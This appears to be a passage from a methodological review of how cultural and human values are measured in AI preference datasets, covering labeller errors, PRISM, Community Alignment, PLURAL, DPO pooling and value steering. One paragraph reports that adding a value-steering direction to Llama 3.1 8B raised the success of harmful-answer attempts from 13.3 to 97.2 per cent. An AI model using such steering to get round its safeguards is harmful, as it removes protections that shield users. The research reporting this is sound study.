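If half the pairs had errors, the figure would be 50 per cent and the preference would disappear. Confusing neighbouring values also does less harm, because an answer that supports one often supports the other, and the wrong label is then partly right.

Neighbouring values can still belong to different groups. If a model mistakes a protective act for an attempt to dominate, it labels the act as power instead of security, which moves it from conservation to self-enhancement. In the Russian test, 55.5 per cent of errors put a value in the wrong group. Overall, the models' labels overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. Errors within a group can matter too. Universalism and benevolence both belong to self-transcendence, but a team needs to distinguish them to know whether its data favour strangers as well as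 friends.

#### What helps a labeller

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested several remedies on English news articles and political manifestos. The task was to mark which of 19 refined Schwartz values, if any, each sentence expresses. About half of the sentences express none and 6 per cent express several, so a labeller who had to choose exactly one value per sentence would be wrong about more than half of them.

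Showing the whole document instead of a single sentence raised the scores of two trained classifiers by 2.5 and 3.8 points out of 100, but didn't consistently help three language models not trained for the task. Short notes that defined the values and contrasted neighbouring ones were more reliable and helped every kind of model. The notes had to be relevant to the sentence to help the language models, while the trained classifiers gained mainly from being given any descriptions of the values. Larger models were not always better, so a team may gain more from a good note on how tradition differs from conformity than from a larger labeller.

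#### Calibrating against people

Calibration means having people label a sample, measuring how the model's labels differ from theirs, and correcting the model or its counts. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) removed spam and impersonal posts from a set of posts on the social network VKontakte before a language model labelled the rest, and they paid particular attention to checking its labels. In *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (2026), they calibrated a language model's labels and used them to build a smaller classifier.

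Stock phrases can make it hard for labellers to tell which values an answer favours. Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya (2023), in *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media*, warn that such phrases are more common in posts than authentic expressions of personal values. Language models' answers also contain stock phrases. If both answers to the family shop request begin by saying how much family matters, a labeller might tag both as benevolence, although only one tries to help the parents.

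Calibration also depends on what the ratings are compared with. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compared a language model's ratings with people's on 4,503 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's typical error against the average rating was 1.45 points, while a single person's error against the other raters was 1.74. The researchers conclude that the model predicts the consensus at least as well as the average person does.

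That is less useful when people are divided, because a model can match the average of two opposed groups without matching either. If the groups come from different countries, the average hides the difference that a cross-cultural audit is meant to find.

### How a labeller's culture enters the label

Where most grown children help to keep a family business going, a labeller may see answer A to the shop request as ordinary good advice and tick "neither" for tradition. Elsewhere, the same answer may stand out as traditional. This is the reference-group effect again, and it changes how often tradition seems to occur. Culture can also change which value a labeller names, as it did for the British and Brazilian students who matched examples to values.

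The labellers may also come from a different culture than the annotators. If Americans label pairs that Indian annotators judged, the audit measures how Indians respond to what Americans call tradition. That can be useful to know, but it isn't the same as how much Indians value tradition.

Model labellers can disagree about which answers show a trait. Findeis and colleagues labelled the same answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro were more polite than GPT-4o's by Gemini's labels (a strength of +0.47) but less polite by Claude's (−0.22). Such reversals were rare, since the two labellers agreed on the direction of 95.5 per cent of the results that were statistically significant for both. Findeis and colleagues can't tell whether the labellers favoured their own model family or understood some traits differently. Either way, a team that used only one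 labeller would have confidently published a politeness result whose direction depended on which model it had picked.

### A step-by-step audit

1. **Fix the level of analysis.** For a question about what individual annotators reward, use dimensions that describe individuals, such as Schwartz's ten values. To compare countries, calculate each annotator's result first, then average within countries and report how many annotators each average includes. Don't score single answers on Hofstede's dimensions.

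2. **Allow several labels and "none".** Give labellers the request, both answers, and definitions that explain how neighbouring values differ. For each value, ask which answer supports it more, and accept "both equally" and "neither" as separate replies. The team needs that distinction to know whether a value was absent or merely didn't separate the answers.

3. **Score direction within pairs.** Hide which answer the annotator preferred, and show the answers in both orders. Buyl and colleagues did the latter and found that GPT-4o's choice depended on the order in 0.7 per cent of HH-RLHF cases and 3 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF cases, which they left out. Report how often each value occurs, how often it separates the answers, how often it wins, and the interval. Compare answers of similar length, and read some of the pairs behind any large effect, because a value can lose merely by being off topic.

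4. **Keep annotator identities.** A code for each person is enough. Suppose one annotator judged 12 of the 25 pairs that differ on tradition and rejected the traditional answer every time. The others then preferred it in 8 of 13, and the apparent dislike of tradition belongs to one person. Codes can also reveal minorities. Annotators in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of them preferred paragraphs.

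5. **Test labellers by language and culture.** Have people from each main group of annotators label the same pairs in their own language, and compare their labels with one another and with the model's. A random 200 pairs from the invented audit would include only about eight that involve tradition, so add pairs that at least one labeller has already marked for each rare value. Look at which values each group mixes up as well as at overall agreement. Repeat the audit with a model from another family, and treat any result that changes direction as unresolved.

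6. **Compare at least two frameworks on the same data.** Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, also studied votes from Chatbot Arena, but they had GPT-4o suggest in its own words why people had preferred the winning answer. Clarity came up in 48 per cent of cases, thoroughness in 39 per cent and conciseness in 15 per cent. On a different sample of Arena votes, Findeis and colleagues found that annotators tended to reject the more concise answer. Both results can be right, because conciseness can win many pairs and lose more, and GPT-4o was explaining only the wins. For values, a team could score the same pairs with Schwartz's ten values and with a list drawn up by people from the annotators' own countries. If annotators often prefer answers that support filial piety on the local list, while tradition and conformity show no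 clear direction, Schwartz's categories are probably too broad for those pairs.

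## Datasets built from survey answers and from raters in many countries

A team that wants data from more than one culture can recruit raters in several countries to judge a model's answers, or have a language model turn responses from an existing value survey into preference pairs. Raters choose between actual model answers, but they are all people who do this kind of work online. Surveys reach representative samples in dozens of countries, but the respondents never see the answers they supposedly prefer.

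### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Participants described themselves, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then held up to six conversations with language models, some about the participants' values or something controversial in their country, and rated the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset links every rating to a code for the person who gave it.

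PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, the number usually given in descriptions of the dataset, but they live in 38. Nearly half of the participants live in the United States (386) or the United Kingdom (340). Seven other countries have 54 to 86 participants each, and the rest have at most 18. Nine participants were born in India, but none live there. Participants had to be fluent in English, and all of Prolific's eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa.

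These numbers limit what PRISM can show about countries. An average based on nine people has a margin of error of about 0.65 standard deviations, which is wider than the typical gap of 0.39 between two countries on a value. Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 models separately for each region. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. But only 60 participants came from Asia, and rankings based on even 100 people were noisy. Kirk and colleagues warn against treating regions as cultures, since 94 per cent of their Middle Eastern participants were from Israel.

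Participants also chose their own topics, so two countries' ratings may differ partly because people talked about different things. Americans, for example, brought up abortion more often than people from any other region.

PRISM is more informative about individuals. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it to study models personalised to single users, and notes that few datasets have the necessary features. But the median participant made only 19 comparisons, and few of those will involve any particular value. The slider scores also have the response-style problems of any rating scale. In hindsight, Kirk and colleagues think they should perhaps have asked for rankings instead of scores, or for both.

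### Community Alignment

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, paying them $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
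| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People who judged the same request | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 requests |
| People in subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | 473 (US, UK) | 2,215 (all five countries) |

If many people in India and many in Italy judge the same four answers, a team can separate the individual and country levels of analysis by comparing the disagreement within each country with the difference between the two. In PRISM, this comparison depends on finding people who happened to ask nearly the same thing.

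Zhang, Milli and colleagues avoid calling their balanced subsets "representative" because the subsets were not matched on education or region. They use that word only for a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, for which the polling company YouGov matched the samples on both. Each participant in this survey saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose the best of four answers to each. For most requests, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer.

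In every country, people's choices placed them in all four quarters of the map. Almost all the English answers from 21 language models fell in the quarter for secular and self-expression values, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

Some of the spread among people is noise. About 70 per cent of the requests concerned the two axes, so each person probably answered about seven per axis. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers would average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a score based on only seven picks would typically be off by about 0.15. People with no preferences would therefore also be spread across all four quarters. The models answered every request, so chance affected their scores less.

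When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one favoured traditional values in only 15 per cent of cases. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised that to 60 per cent. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this second method for the Community Alignment dataset.

### How PLURAL turns survey answers into pairs

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) describes two obstacles to training on the World Values Survey. The survey's 290 questions have fixed response scales rather than requests with ranked answers, and many of the responses are sensitive. *PLURAL*, which Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues released in July 2026, addresses the format problem by having language models write the requests and answers.

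Agarwal and colleagues started from the joint data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study for 2017 to 2022. They put questions that interviewers had asked together back into 59 groups, such as the list of qualities that children should learn.

They then used a distinction from Rokeach to decide which groups to keep. Prescriptive beliefs are about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. Descriptive beliefs are about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. The researchers classed convictions such as belief in God, and personal practices such as attending religious services, as primitive beliefs. Two of them sorted the groups independently and agreed on 79.7 per cent, with a kappa of 0.65. The 35 groups that either had called prescriptive were kept. After a second look at the rest, the researchers added six and dropped the other 18, which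 left 41 groups.

The filter is looser than Schwartz's definition of a value. It keeps questions about attitudes, such as whether bribery can be justified and whether men have more right to a job than women. It also excludes questions about belief in God and religious attendance, although religion is one of the topics on which countries differ most.

PLURAL covers 20 countries, with 100 respondents from each. Five (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe) were already part of the evaluation, and Agarwal and colleagues drew the other 15 evenly from the cultural groups of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The list includes Iceland and North Macedonia but no Arab country. Each country's respondents match its population's mix of sex, age and education, and simulations showed that 100 people were enough for a close match on those three.

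For each respondent and question group, a language model received the questions and the person's answers and demographic details. It wrote five realistic requests, each with one answer the person should prefer and one they should not. A model then expanded these short answers into assistant-style replies. Three models shared the work, which was all in English. Five pairs for each of 41 groups and 2,000 people would make 410,000, but Agarwal and colleagues give the total as about 500,000.

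In one published example, a factory worker's colleagues are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer is that the worker should report the danger instead of joining. The survey respondent had presumably told an interviewer that they would not join an unofficial strike, but they might have answered differently if asked about a factory where people were getting hurt.

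The instructions also tell the model to take a side, so the preferred answers for a respondent who considers family "rather important" can be as emphatic as those for someone who considers it "very important".

Agarwal and colleagues read 50 random examples and found that 98 per cent matched the survey answers they were based on. A few details were wrong for the country, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Similar respondents rarely received near-identical requests. These checks show that the models followed the survey answers, but they do not show that the respondents would have chosen the preferred replies.

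### Why many small differences identify a country

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could identify which of the five evaluation countries a respondent came from, based on their survey answers. It was right 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

They then repeated the test on the generated data. Like Movva and colleagues, they represented each pair by the numerical difference between its two answers, then averaged these differences for each respondent. Using these averages, the classifier was right 78.0 per cent of the time.

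Such high accuracy is possible even though country accounts for little of the variance in any one value, because small differences add up when many answers are combined. Suppose two countries' averages differ by 0.3 within-country standard deviations on each of 40 survey items, and the items are unrelated to each other within each country. Country then accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in each item, and someone who guesses a person's country from one item will be right 56 per cent of the time.

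When the 40 items are added together, the gap between the countries becomes 40 times as large, but the random variation grows only by the square root of 40. In standard deviations, the combined gap is

0.3 × √40 ≈ 1.90

and the share of correct guesses is

Φ(1.90 / 2) ≈ 0.83

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. The two countries can therefore be told apart about 83 per cent of the time.

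Although 40 answers together identify a person's country fairly well, knowing the country hardly helps to predict any one of them. If a team knows only that a person comes from the higher-scoring country and guesses that they are above the midpoint on an item, it will be right 56 per cent of the time.

Answers to real survey items are correlated, which usually weakens the effect. If all 40 items correlated at 0.1 within each country and all the differences between countries were in the same direction, accuracy would fall to 67 per cent. The PLURAL classifier was more accurate than that even with five countries to choose from, probably because some of its questions concern attitudes on which countries differ by far more than 0.3.

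The 78.0 per cent shows that the generated pairs contain information about country, but some of it may not come from the respondents' values. The models were given each person's demographic details, and the published requests from Zimbabwe mention the country by name. A model could have added details it associates with Zimbabwe to the preferred answer. Subtracting the dispreferred answer removes only what the two answers share. A stricter test would combine a Japanese respondent's survey answers with a Zimbabwean's demographic details and check which country the classifier predicted.

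Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the pairs preserve the differences between people within each country. They measured the distance between every two respondents from the same country, in both the survey and the generated data, and divided it by the average distance in that dataset. The two sets of distances differed by about 5 per cent of the average, so generation did not turn everyone in a country into the same stereotype. But the comparison measures only how spread out people are, so it would give the same result if the pairs had made each person resemble the wrong compatriots.

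### From individual answers to one model per country

Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for each of the five evaluation countries, using DPO on about 18,000 pairs per country. They tested the versions on 900 dilemmas, 100 for each of GLOBE's nine cultural dimensions. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's published GLOBE scores.

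Training reduced the average error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Telling the untrained model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3 per cent. In a separate test for India, 5,000 pairs written for invented Indian personas reduced the error by 7.0 per cent, while 5,000 PLURAL pairs reduced it by 18.1 per cent. The survey data therefore seem to add information beyond a model's general representation of India.

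The errors are still large. India's error fell from 1.30 to 0.94 points, but the average difference between any two of the five countries' GLOBE profiles is only 0.49 points. The Indian model was therefore about twice as far from India's profile as one country's profile typically is from another's.

Most of the improvement may not be specific to any country either. The Indian model's error fell by 0.36 points, so its scores must have moved by at least that much, but the trained models differed from one another by only 0.09 points on average. Training on each country's data seems to have moved the model in much the same direction. Scoring the Japanese model against India's profile, and the Indian model against Japan's, would show how much of the gain depends on the country.

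As in Jeripity Venkata's comparison, the judge's scale and GLOBE's have only their end points in common, so a shift shared by all the replies could reduce every error. Any training that moved replies towards the range where most countries' averages lie would therefore look like cultural alignment.

#### How pooling favours the majority

The trained models preserved only 18 per cent of the variation between the five countries' profiles. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this loss to the training method, and the DPO formula helps to explain it. Suppose that 55 per cent of a country's respondents prefer answer A to the family shop request and 45 per cent prefer answer B. DPO's average loss is then smallest when

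σ( β · [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] ) = 0.55

With β at 0.1, as in PLURAL, the bracket has to be about 2.0, so A's probability relative to B's rises more than sevenfold. A model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would then give A 88 per cent of the time. It would give A 98 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of respondents preferred A, and practically always if 80 per cent did, so two countries with clearly different levels of support for A would end up with almost the same model.

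Real training stops well short of this point, and no two respondents in PLURAL have exactly the same pairs, but the tendency is the same. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, which trains a model to reproduce the proportions of those answers, preserved 30 per cent of the variation after two passes through the data. The test may not have shown everything the models learned, because they always chose the most probable next word. A model that had learned the 55–45 split exactly would still tend to give the majority's answer every time.

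*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) proposes turning individuals' survey answers into short descriptions of where each person stands on several value dimensions. A model answers a question once for each description. Researchers add up the answers only after that, so the result can show a split within a country.

#### What the human judges were asked

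Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific. Each judge saw ten dilemmas, each with two replies, and chose the reply "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. Judges chose the PLURAL model's reply over the untrained model's with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The probability was 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil when the other reply came from a model trained on Community Alignment. The dilemmas came from the 36 on which the models' automated scores differed most, so the PLURAL model's advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary requests.

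Agarwal and colleagues asked the judges about what is common in their country, not about their own preferences, because they reasoned that a small group of online workers can't represent a country but can describe it. In India, 53 of the 68 judges were men and 52 were under 30, so their personal preferences would have been a poor guide to the country's. One Japanese judge wrote that Japanese society stresses harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

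Judgements of what is typical have a weakness of their own, because people may simply recognise a stereotype.

#### Which claims the evaluation supports

PLURAL starts at the individual level, with one person's survey answers, and moves to the culture level when training pools the respondents. Both tests are also at the culture level. Agarwal and colleagues chose GLOBE because it comes from different people and a different theory, so a model can't do well merely by reproducing the questions in PLURAL's survey. That is a sensible reason, but they acknowledge that GLOBE surveyed middle managers rather than the general population. They also describe country averages as only one possible target for alignment.

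The tests suggest that training on PLURAL moves a model somewhat closer to a country's average profile and to what judges in India and Japan consider typical. They provide no evidence that the Indian model suits a particular Indian user, and inferring this from group results would be the fallacy of division. A team could test individual fit with PLURAL's individual data by training on some of a respondent's answers and checking whether the model predicts the rest better than the national average does.

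### Mapping one survey onto another framework

Some researchers use survey answers to score people on values that the survey was not designed to measure. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared 106 language models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. To get scores on Schwartz's ten values, they had five language models label 242 of the survey's questions as counting for each value (+1), against it (−1) or not at all (0). They then used these signs to combine each respondent's answers into a score for each value.

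This mapping assumes that each labelled answer expresses the value, although many of the survey's questions are about attitudes or beliefs. It also weights barely related and closely related questions equally. Finally, it assumes that the signs are the same in every country, which is doubtful given Sokolov's results for several Muslim countries.

Many weak indicators can together make a good measure, for the same reason that 40 small differences can identify a country. If 24 questions each correlate at only 0.2 with a value and have nothing else in common, their sum correlates with it at about 0.7. But it is hard to find questions that have nothing else in common. If religious belief influences the answers to most of the questions labelled as tradition, the sum will largely measure religious belief.

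The mapped scores rank universalism, power and conformity as humanity's three highest values. This doesn't fit the widely shared priorities that Fischer and Schwartz found with questions written to measure values. Power's high rank is more likely due to the labels than to the respondents' own priorities.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also sorted the respondents into five types and described each country by its mix of types. Like the method of Witte and colleagues, this distinguishes a country whose people are divided over a value from one whose people are indifferent to it. But the types depend on the mapped scores. About 24 per cent of respondents belong to a type with low scores on all ten values, even those that oppose each other. This pattern looks more like a habit of answering or an effect of the scoring than a set of priorities.

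Most of the leading models were closest to the rarest type, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The models answered the same questions as people, so their answers differ from most people's however the values are labeled. The labels matter for the claim that the difference consists of stimulation and power.

Researchers could test the mapping with earlier World Values Survey data, which include one question for each of Schwartz's values. They could check, separately for each country, whether respondents' mapped scores agree with their scores from those questions.

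### Quotas, weights and minorities

Quotas set in advance how many people to recruit from each group, while weighting corrects the proportions afterwards by counting some people more than others. PRISM's American and British samples had quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, but the participants still didn't match the census, so Kirk and colleagues selected subsets that came closer. The American subset kept 230 of the 297 eligible people and still had too many white participants. A sample of 300 can't match the census exactly, because the census proportions called for 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24.

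Weighting keeps everyone in the data but makes the results less precise. Suppose that a minority makes up 10 per cent of a country but only 4 of its 200 raters. To restore the right proportions, each of the four has to count five times and everyone else about 0.92 times. If w is a rater's weight, the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 200² / 265 ≈ 151

The weighted average is thus about as precise as one from 151 equally weighted raters. The minority's result still depends on four people and would move by 25 percentage points if one of them had chosen differently. Recruiting 40 members of the minority and then weighting them down would give a much more precise estimate of the group's choices.

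Weighting can't represent people who are missing from a dataset, such as residents of India in PRISM. It also can't correct for differences between raters and the people they are meant to represent. A 60-year-old Mexican who takes paid surveys in English may have unusual values for her age and country, and giving her answers more weight wouldn't make them more typical.

PLURAL avoids this problem by starting from national samples, but its 100 respondents per country match the population only on sex, age and education. A religious or ethnic minority that makes up 2 per cent of a population would be missing from about 13 per cent of random samples of that size. A minority that makes up 5 per cent would have two or fewer members in about 12 per cent of such samples.

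Sampling equal numbers per country is also a form of weighting. Iceland and China each supply 100 of PLURAL's 2,000 respondents. This is efficient for comparing countries, because each country's average is about equally precise. But if a team trained one model on all 20 countries, an Icelander would count several thousand times as much as a Chinese person.

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to examine who benefits when a particular group chooses a model for everyone. They drew samples of participants, found the model that each sample rated highest, and checked how other people had rated it. Small samples were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. When 100 American men chose, the results were worse for everyone else than when a representative sample of 100 did. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole population seemed to improve even though non-white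 participants were worse off, so a team that looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel.

Even a perfectly representative panel will disappoint many people if it chooses a single model. The most popular model among Americans was the favourite in only 45 per cent of the conversations in which it appeared. Training on pooled pairs creates a similar problem for minorities. Even when a minority's share of the pairs matches its share of the population, DPO will train the model to give the majority's answer nearly every time if most of the majority prefers the other answer.

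## How values group when models are trained on them

Training a model to favour one value usually changes how it treats others. For example, a model trained on preference pairs that favour tradition may also become more deferential to bosses. Schwartz's circle describes which values tend to go together in people, but researchers have to test separately whether it also describes the side effects of training. The value dimensions found among individuals can differ from those found among countries, and a model may differ from both.

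### Training on one value at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained copies of language models on one value each and measured the effect on the other values. They took the values from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how its model Claude should behave. Earlier researchers had broken it into 211 principles. Liu and colleagues dropped principles that could not be shown in a single exchange or that had no workable opposite, then removed duplicates, which left 66.

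The 66 include giving honest feedback on creative work, respecting a user's choice after voicing concerns, and avoiding unnecessary padding. Most are standards of conduct for an assistant, and few would count as values by Schwartz's definition. None involves favouring tradition, power or pleasure.

The four base models came from two families, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, and had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues trained them in two ways:

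- For supervised fine-tuning, another model wrote 5,000 example conversations for each of the 66 values, under instructions to put that value above everything else.
- For DPO, a language model searched six public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, for pairs in which one answer followed a value clearly better. Only 49 of the values had enough examples for 4,000 pairs each.

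In the search, 82 per cent of 334,610 pairs differed clearly on at least one of the 66 values. Bhatia and colleagues had found that paired answers on contested topics such as immigration seldom differ much in stance. But two answers can take the same stance and still differ in how frankly they deliver bad news. Whether preference data contain much information about values therefore depends heavily on what counts as a value.

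To test the trained models, Liu and colleagues used 11,188 scenarios in which two of the values recommend different actions. A language model judged how closely each reply followed a given value, and the average over all scenarios involving that value is a score between 0 and 1. If a is the score before training on some other value and a′ the score afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises

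G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose a team trains a model on honest feedback and then tests how well it respects users' own decisions, with requests like the one about the family shop. If the score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the model has gained 0.10 of the 0.40 it needed to reach a perfect score, so G is 0.25. If the score falls to 0.45, the model has lost 0.15 of its original 0.60, so G is −0.25. A G of 1 means that the model always follows the value after training, and −1 means that it never does. The same rise gives a larger G when the starting score is higher. For example, G is 0.50 for a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, but only 0.06 for a rise from 0.10 to 0.15.

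Training closed an average of 26 to 42 per cent of the gap on the intended value, depending on the model and method. It also had large side effects on other values. For the smaller Qwen model trained with DPO, the average effect on the intended value was 0.33, and the average size of the effect on other values was 0.18.

### Predicting the side effects

Liu and colleagues looked for a way to predict G without training dozens of models. The similarity in meaning between two values' written descriptions was almost no help, correlating at only 0.05 with how training on one value affected the other.

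Descriptions can be misleading about how values group in training. For example, two of the 66 values mention clarifying questions, but one favours raising concerns and asking before starting a task, while the other favours starting right away when the request is clear. Training on one could easily weaken the other.

Similarity of activations did better, with a correlation of 0.45. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. For each value, the model wrote some answers that supported it and some that opposed it. Subtracting the average activations for the opposing answers from those for the supporting answers gives a direction, and two values are similar if their directions point the same way. The correlation could reach at most about 0.89, because this method gives each pair of values a single similarity score, but training on honesty can affect kindness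 more than training on kindness affects honesty.

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranked effects. Much of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour, not from looking inside the model. Liu and colleagues found a correlation between 0.30 and 0.37 when they compared just the text of the supporting and opposing answers, which a team could do without access to a model's activations.

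The figure of 0.05 may slightly understate how well descriptions predict side effects. Liu and colleagues had removed near-duplicates by hand, and similar wording probably predicts side effects best for near-duplicates, such as "honesty" and "truthfulness".

The pattern of side effects was very similar across all four models when they were trained with the same method, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. It was less similar between the two methods, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.69. The methods also used different data, so the difference may come from the examples rather than DPO itself. Either way, the side effects found with one training recipe may poorly predict those of another.

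Liu and colleagues also trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then put an answer that violated those values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model went back to following them. Models were more likely to go back when the values in their set had similar activations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions had no clear relationship with the result.

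### Three taxonomies compared

If activations predict side effects better than descriptions do, a taxonomy based on activations should group values more usefully for training. Liu and colleagues compared such a taxonomy with two existing ones.

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 308,210 conversations with Claude in which the replies depended on judgement rather than mainly on facts. They had Claude name the values in each reply, defined as any considerations about what is good or right that seemed to influence it. This produced 3,307 values. They grouped these by the similarity of their names into 266 clusters, then 26, and finally five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal.

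Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of the total. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9 per cent. Filial piety, which many human questionnaires omit, also appeared, though rarely. Huang and colleagues found a counterpart for each of Schwartz's values, but some matches are loose. For example, they match stimulation partly to intellectual curiosity, which Schwartz would probably place under self-direction.

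*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) introduced LitmusValues, which has 16 categories drawn from theories of human values and from the guidelines that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for their models. In tests on 3,000 dilemmas, models generally ranked privacy high and creativity low. A model's priorities also helped to predict risky behaviour, including on a separate test. Checking whether value categories help to predict behaviour is another reasonable way to judge a taxonomy, and it doesn't require training anything.

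For ValueMap, Liu and colleagues grouped the 266 clusters from *Values in the Wild* by the similarity of their activations in an Olmo model. They named the four resulting categories attunement (supporting people's relationships and emotional growth), rigor (careful reasoning and good work), stewardship (the long-term welfare of society) and integrity (honesty and professional norms).

They then used each taxonomy's method to sort the 49 values from the training experiment and checked whether values in the same category had similar side effects.

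| Taxonomy | What it groups values by | Categories | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in the Wild | Similarity of written names or descriptions | 5 | 0.95 |
| LitmusValues | A language model's matching to 16 set categories | 16 | 1.62 |
| ValueMap | Similarity of activations | 4 | 2.61 |

The score is based on the silhouette, a standard measure of grouping that is high when the members of a category are closer to each other than to the members of the nearest other category. Liu and colleagues compared each silhouette with those of random groupings that had the same category sizes. ValueMap's score of 2.61 means that its silhouette was 2.61 standard deviations above the random average. If the random results follow a bell curve, about 0.5 per cent of random groupings would do as well as ValueMap, 5 per cent as well as LitmusValues and 17 per cent as well as Values in the Wild.

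The score measures how unlikely a grouping is to have arisen by chance, not how cleanly it separates the values. Silhouettes range from −1 to 1, so a silhouette of 0.05 means the categories overlap almost completely. It would still score 2.5 if random groupings averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

ValueMap came first in all eight combinations of model and training method, but its lead varied. For the larger Olmo model trained with DPO, it scored 2.15, while LitmusValues, whose categories are partly based on human theories, scored 2.12. Overall, such categories did better than those based on the wording of values. Liu and colleagues did not test Schwartz's ten values on their own.

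ValueMap's categories also depend on the model that supplies the activations. When Liu and colleagues repeated the grouping with a Qwen model, the two groupings agreed only modestly, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. The models still seem to arrange the values similarly, since the similarities between values had a correlation of 0.82 across the two models. But the arrangement has few natural gaps, so small differences move the category boundaries. The boundaries on Schwartz's circle are partly arbitrary for the same reason.

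### Schwartz's circle inside models

Several researchers have looked for Schwartz's circle directly in models' activations. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, had models answer thousands of real user requests. They sorted the answers by whether each expressed a given value and calculated a direction for each of the ten values, much as Liu and colleagues did. They did this once with a prompt telling the model to hold the value and once without, then extracted what each value's two directions had in common.

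These shared directions roughly formed the circle. Han and colleagues rotated and resized the map to match the theory, and report a fit of about 0.6 to 0.7 for Schwartz's four broad groups, where 1 is perfect. The fit for the ten separate values was better than random arrangements would give.

If each group supplied a single point, the figure for the four groups is weaker evidence than it looks. After the best rotation, reflection and scaling, four random points on a plane would score about 0.5 on average for fit to a square, and would score at least 0.6 about a third of the time. The comparison with random arrangements of ten values is better evidence that the values form a circle.

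The part that prompting added was similar for all ten values rather than arranged in a circle, and it seemed to make the models more compliant in general. When Han and colleagues added this direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time on one test, up from 13.3 per cent. Answers steered with the prompted directions were also less varied and relied on obvious words, such as "achievement" and "goals". A team that writes training data by telling a model to value tradition could therefore get repetitive examples that teach general compliance as well as tradition.

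Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested 20 values: the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory, plus objectivity. They compared several methods of steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes instead of retraining it. Some methods calculate a direction for each value from the difference between answers that express the value and answers that don't. With the best of these methods, the similarities between directions in a base model had a correlation of 0.51 with the similarities predicted by Schwartz's circle. In the version trained to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.33.

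Other methods search for any direction that makes the model choose the desired answers. They steered the chosen value about as well, but their directions were not reliably related to the circle. In the model's behaviour, directions that fitted the circle tended to strengthen neighbouring values and weaken opposite ones, while the other directions had less predictable side effects. Fine-tuning also adjusts a model until it produces the desired answers, so its side effects may not follow the circle even if the model's activations do.

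Some of the correlation may come from the examples, since many express several values at once and neighbouring values are likely to occur together. Abootorabi and colleagues found that the correlations fell but remained significant when they favoured examples with a single label. They probably overstate the significance, however, because the 190 pairs come from only 20 values and are not independent. They also cite an earlier study by Kang and colleagues, which found that values influence each other differently in models than in people.

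#### The Value Alignment Tax

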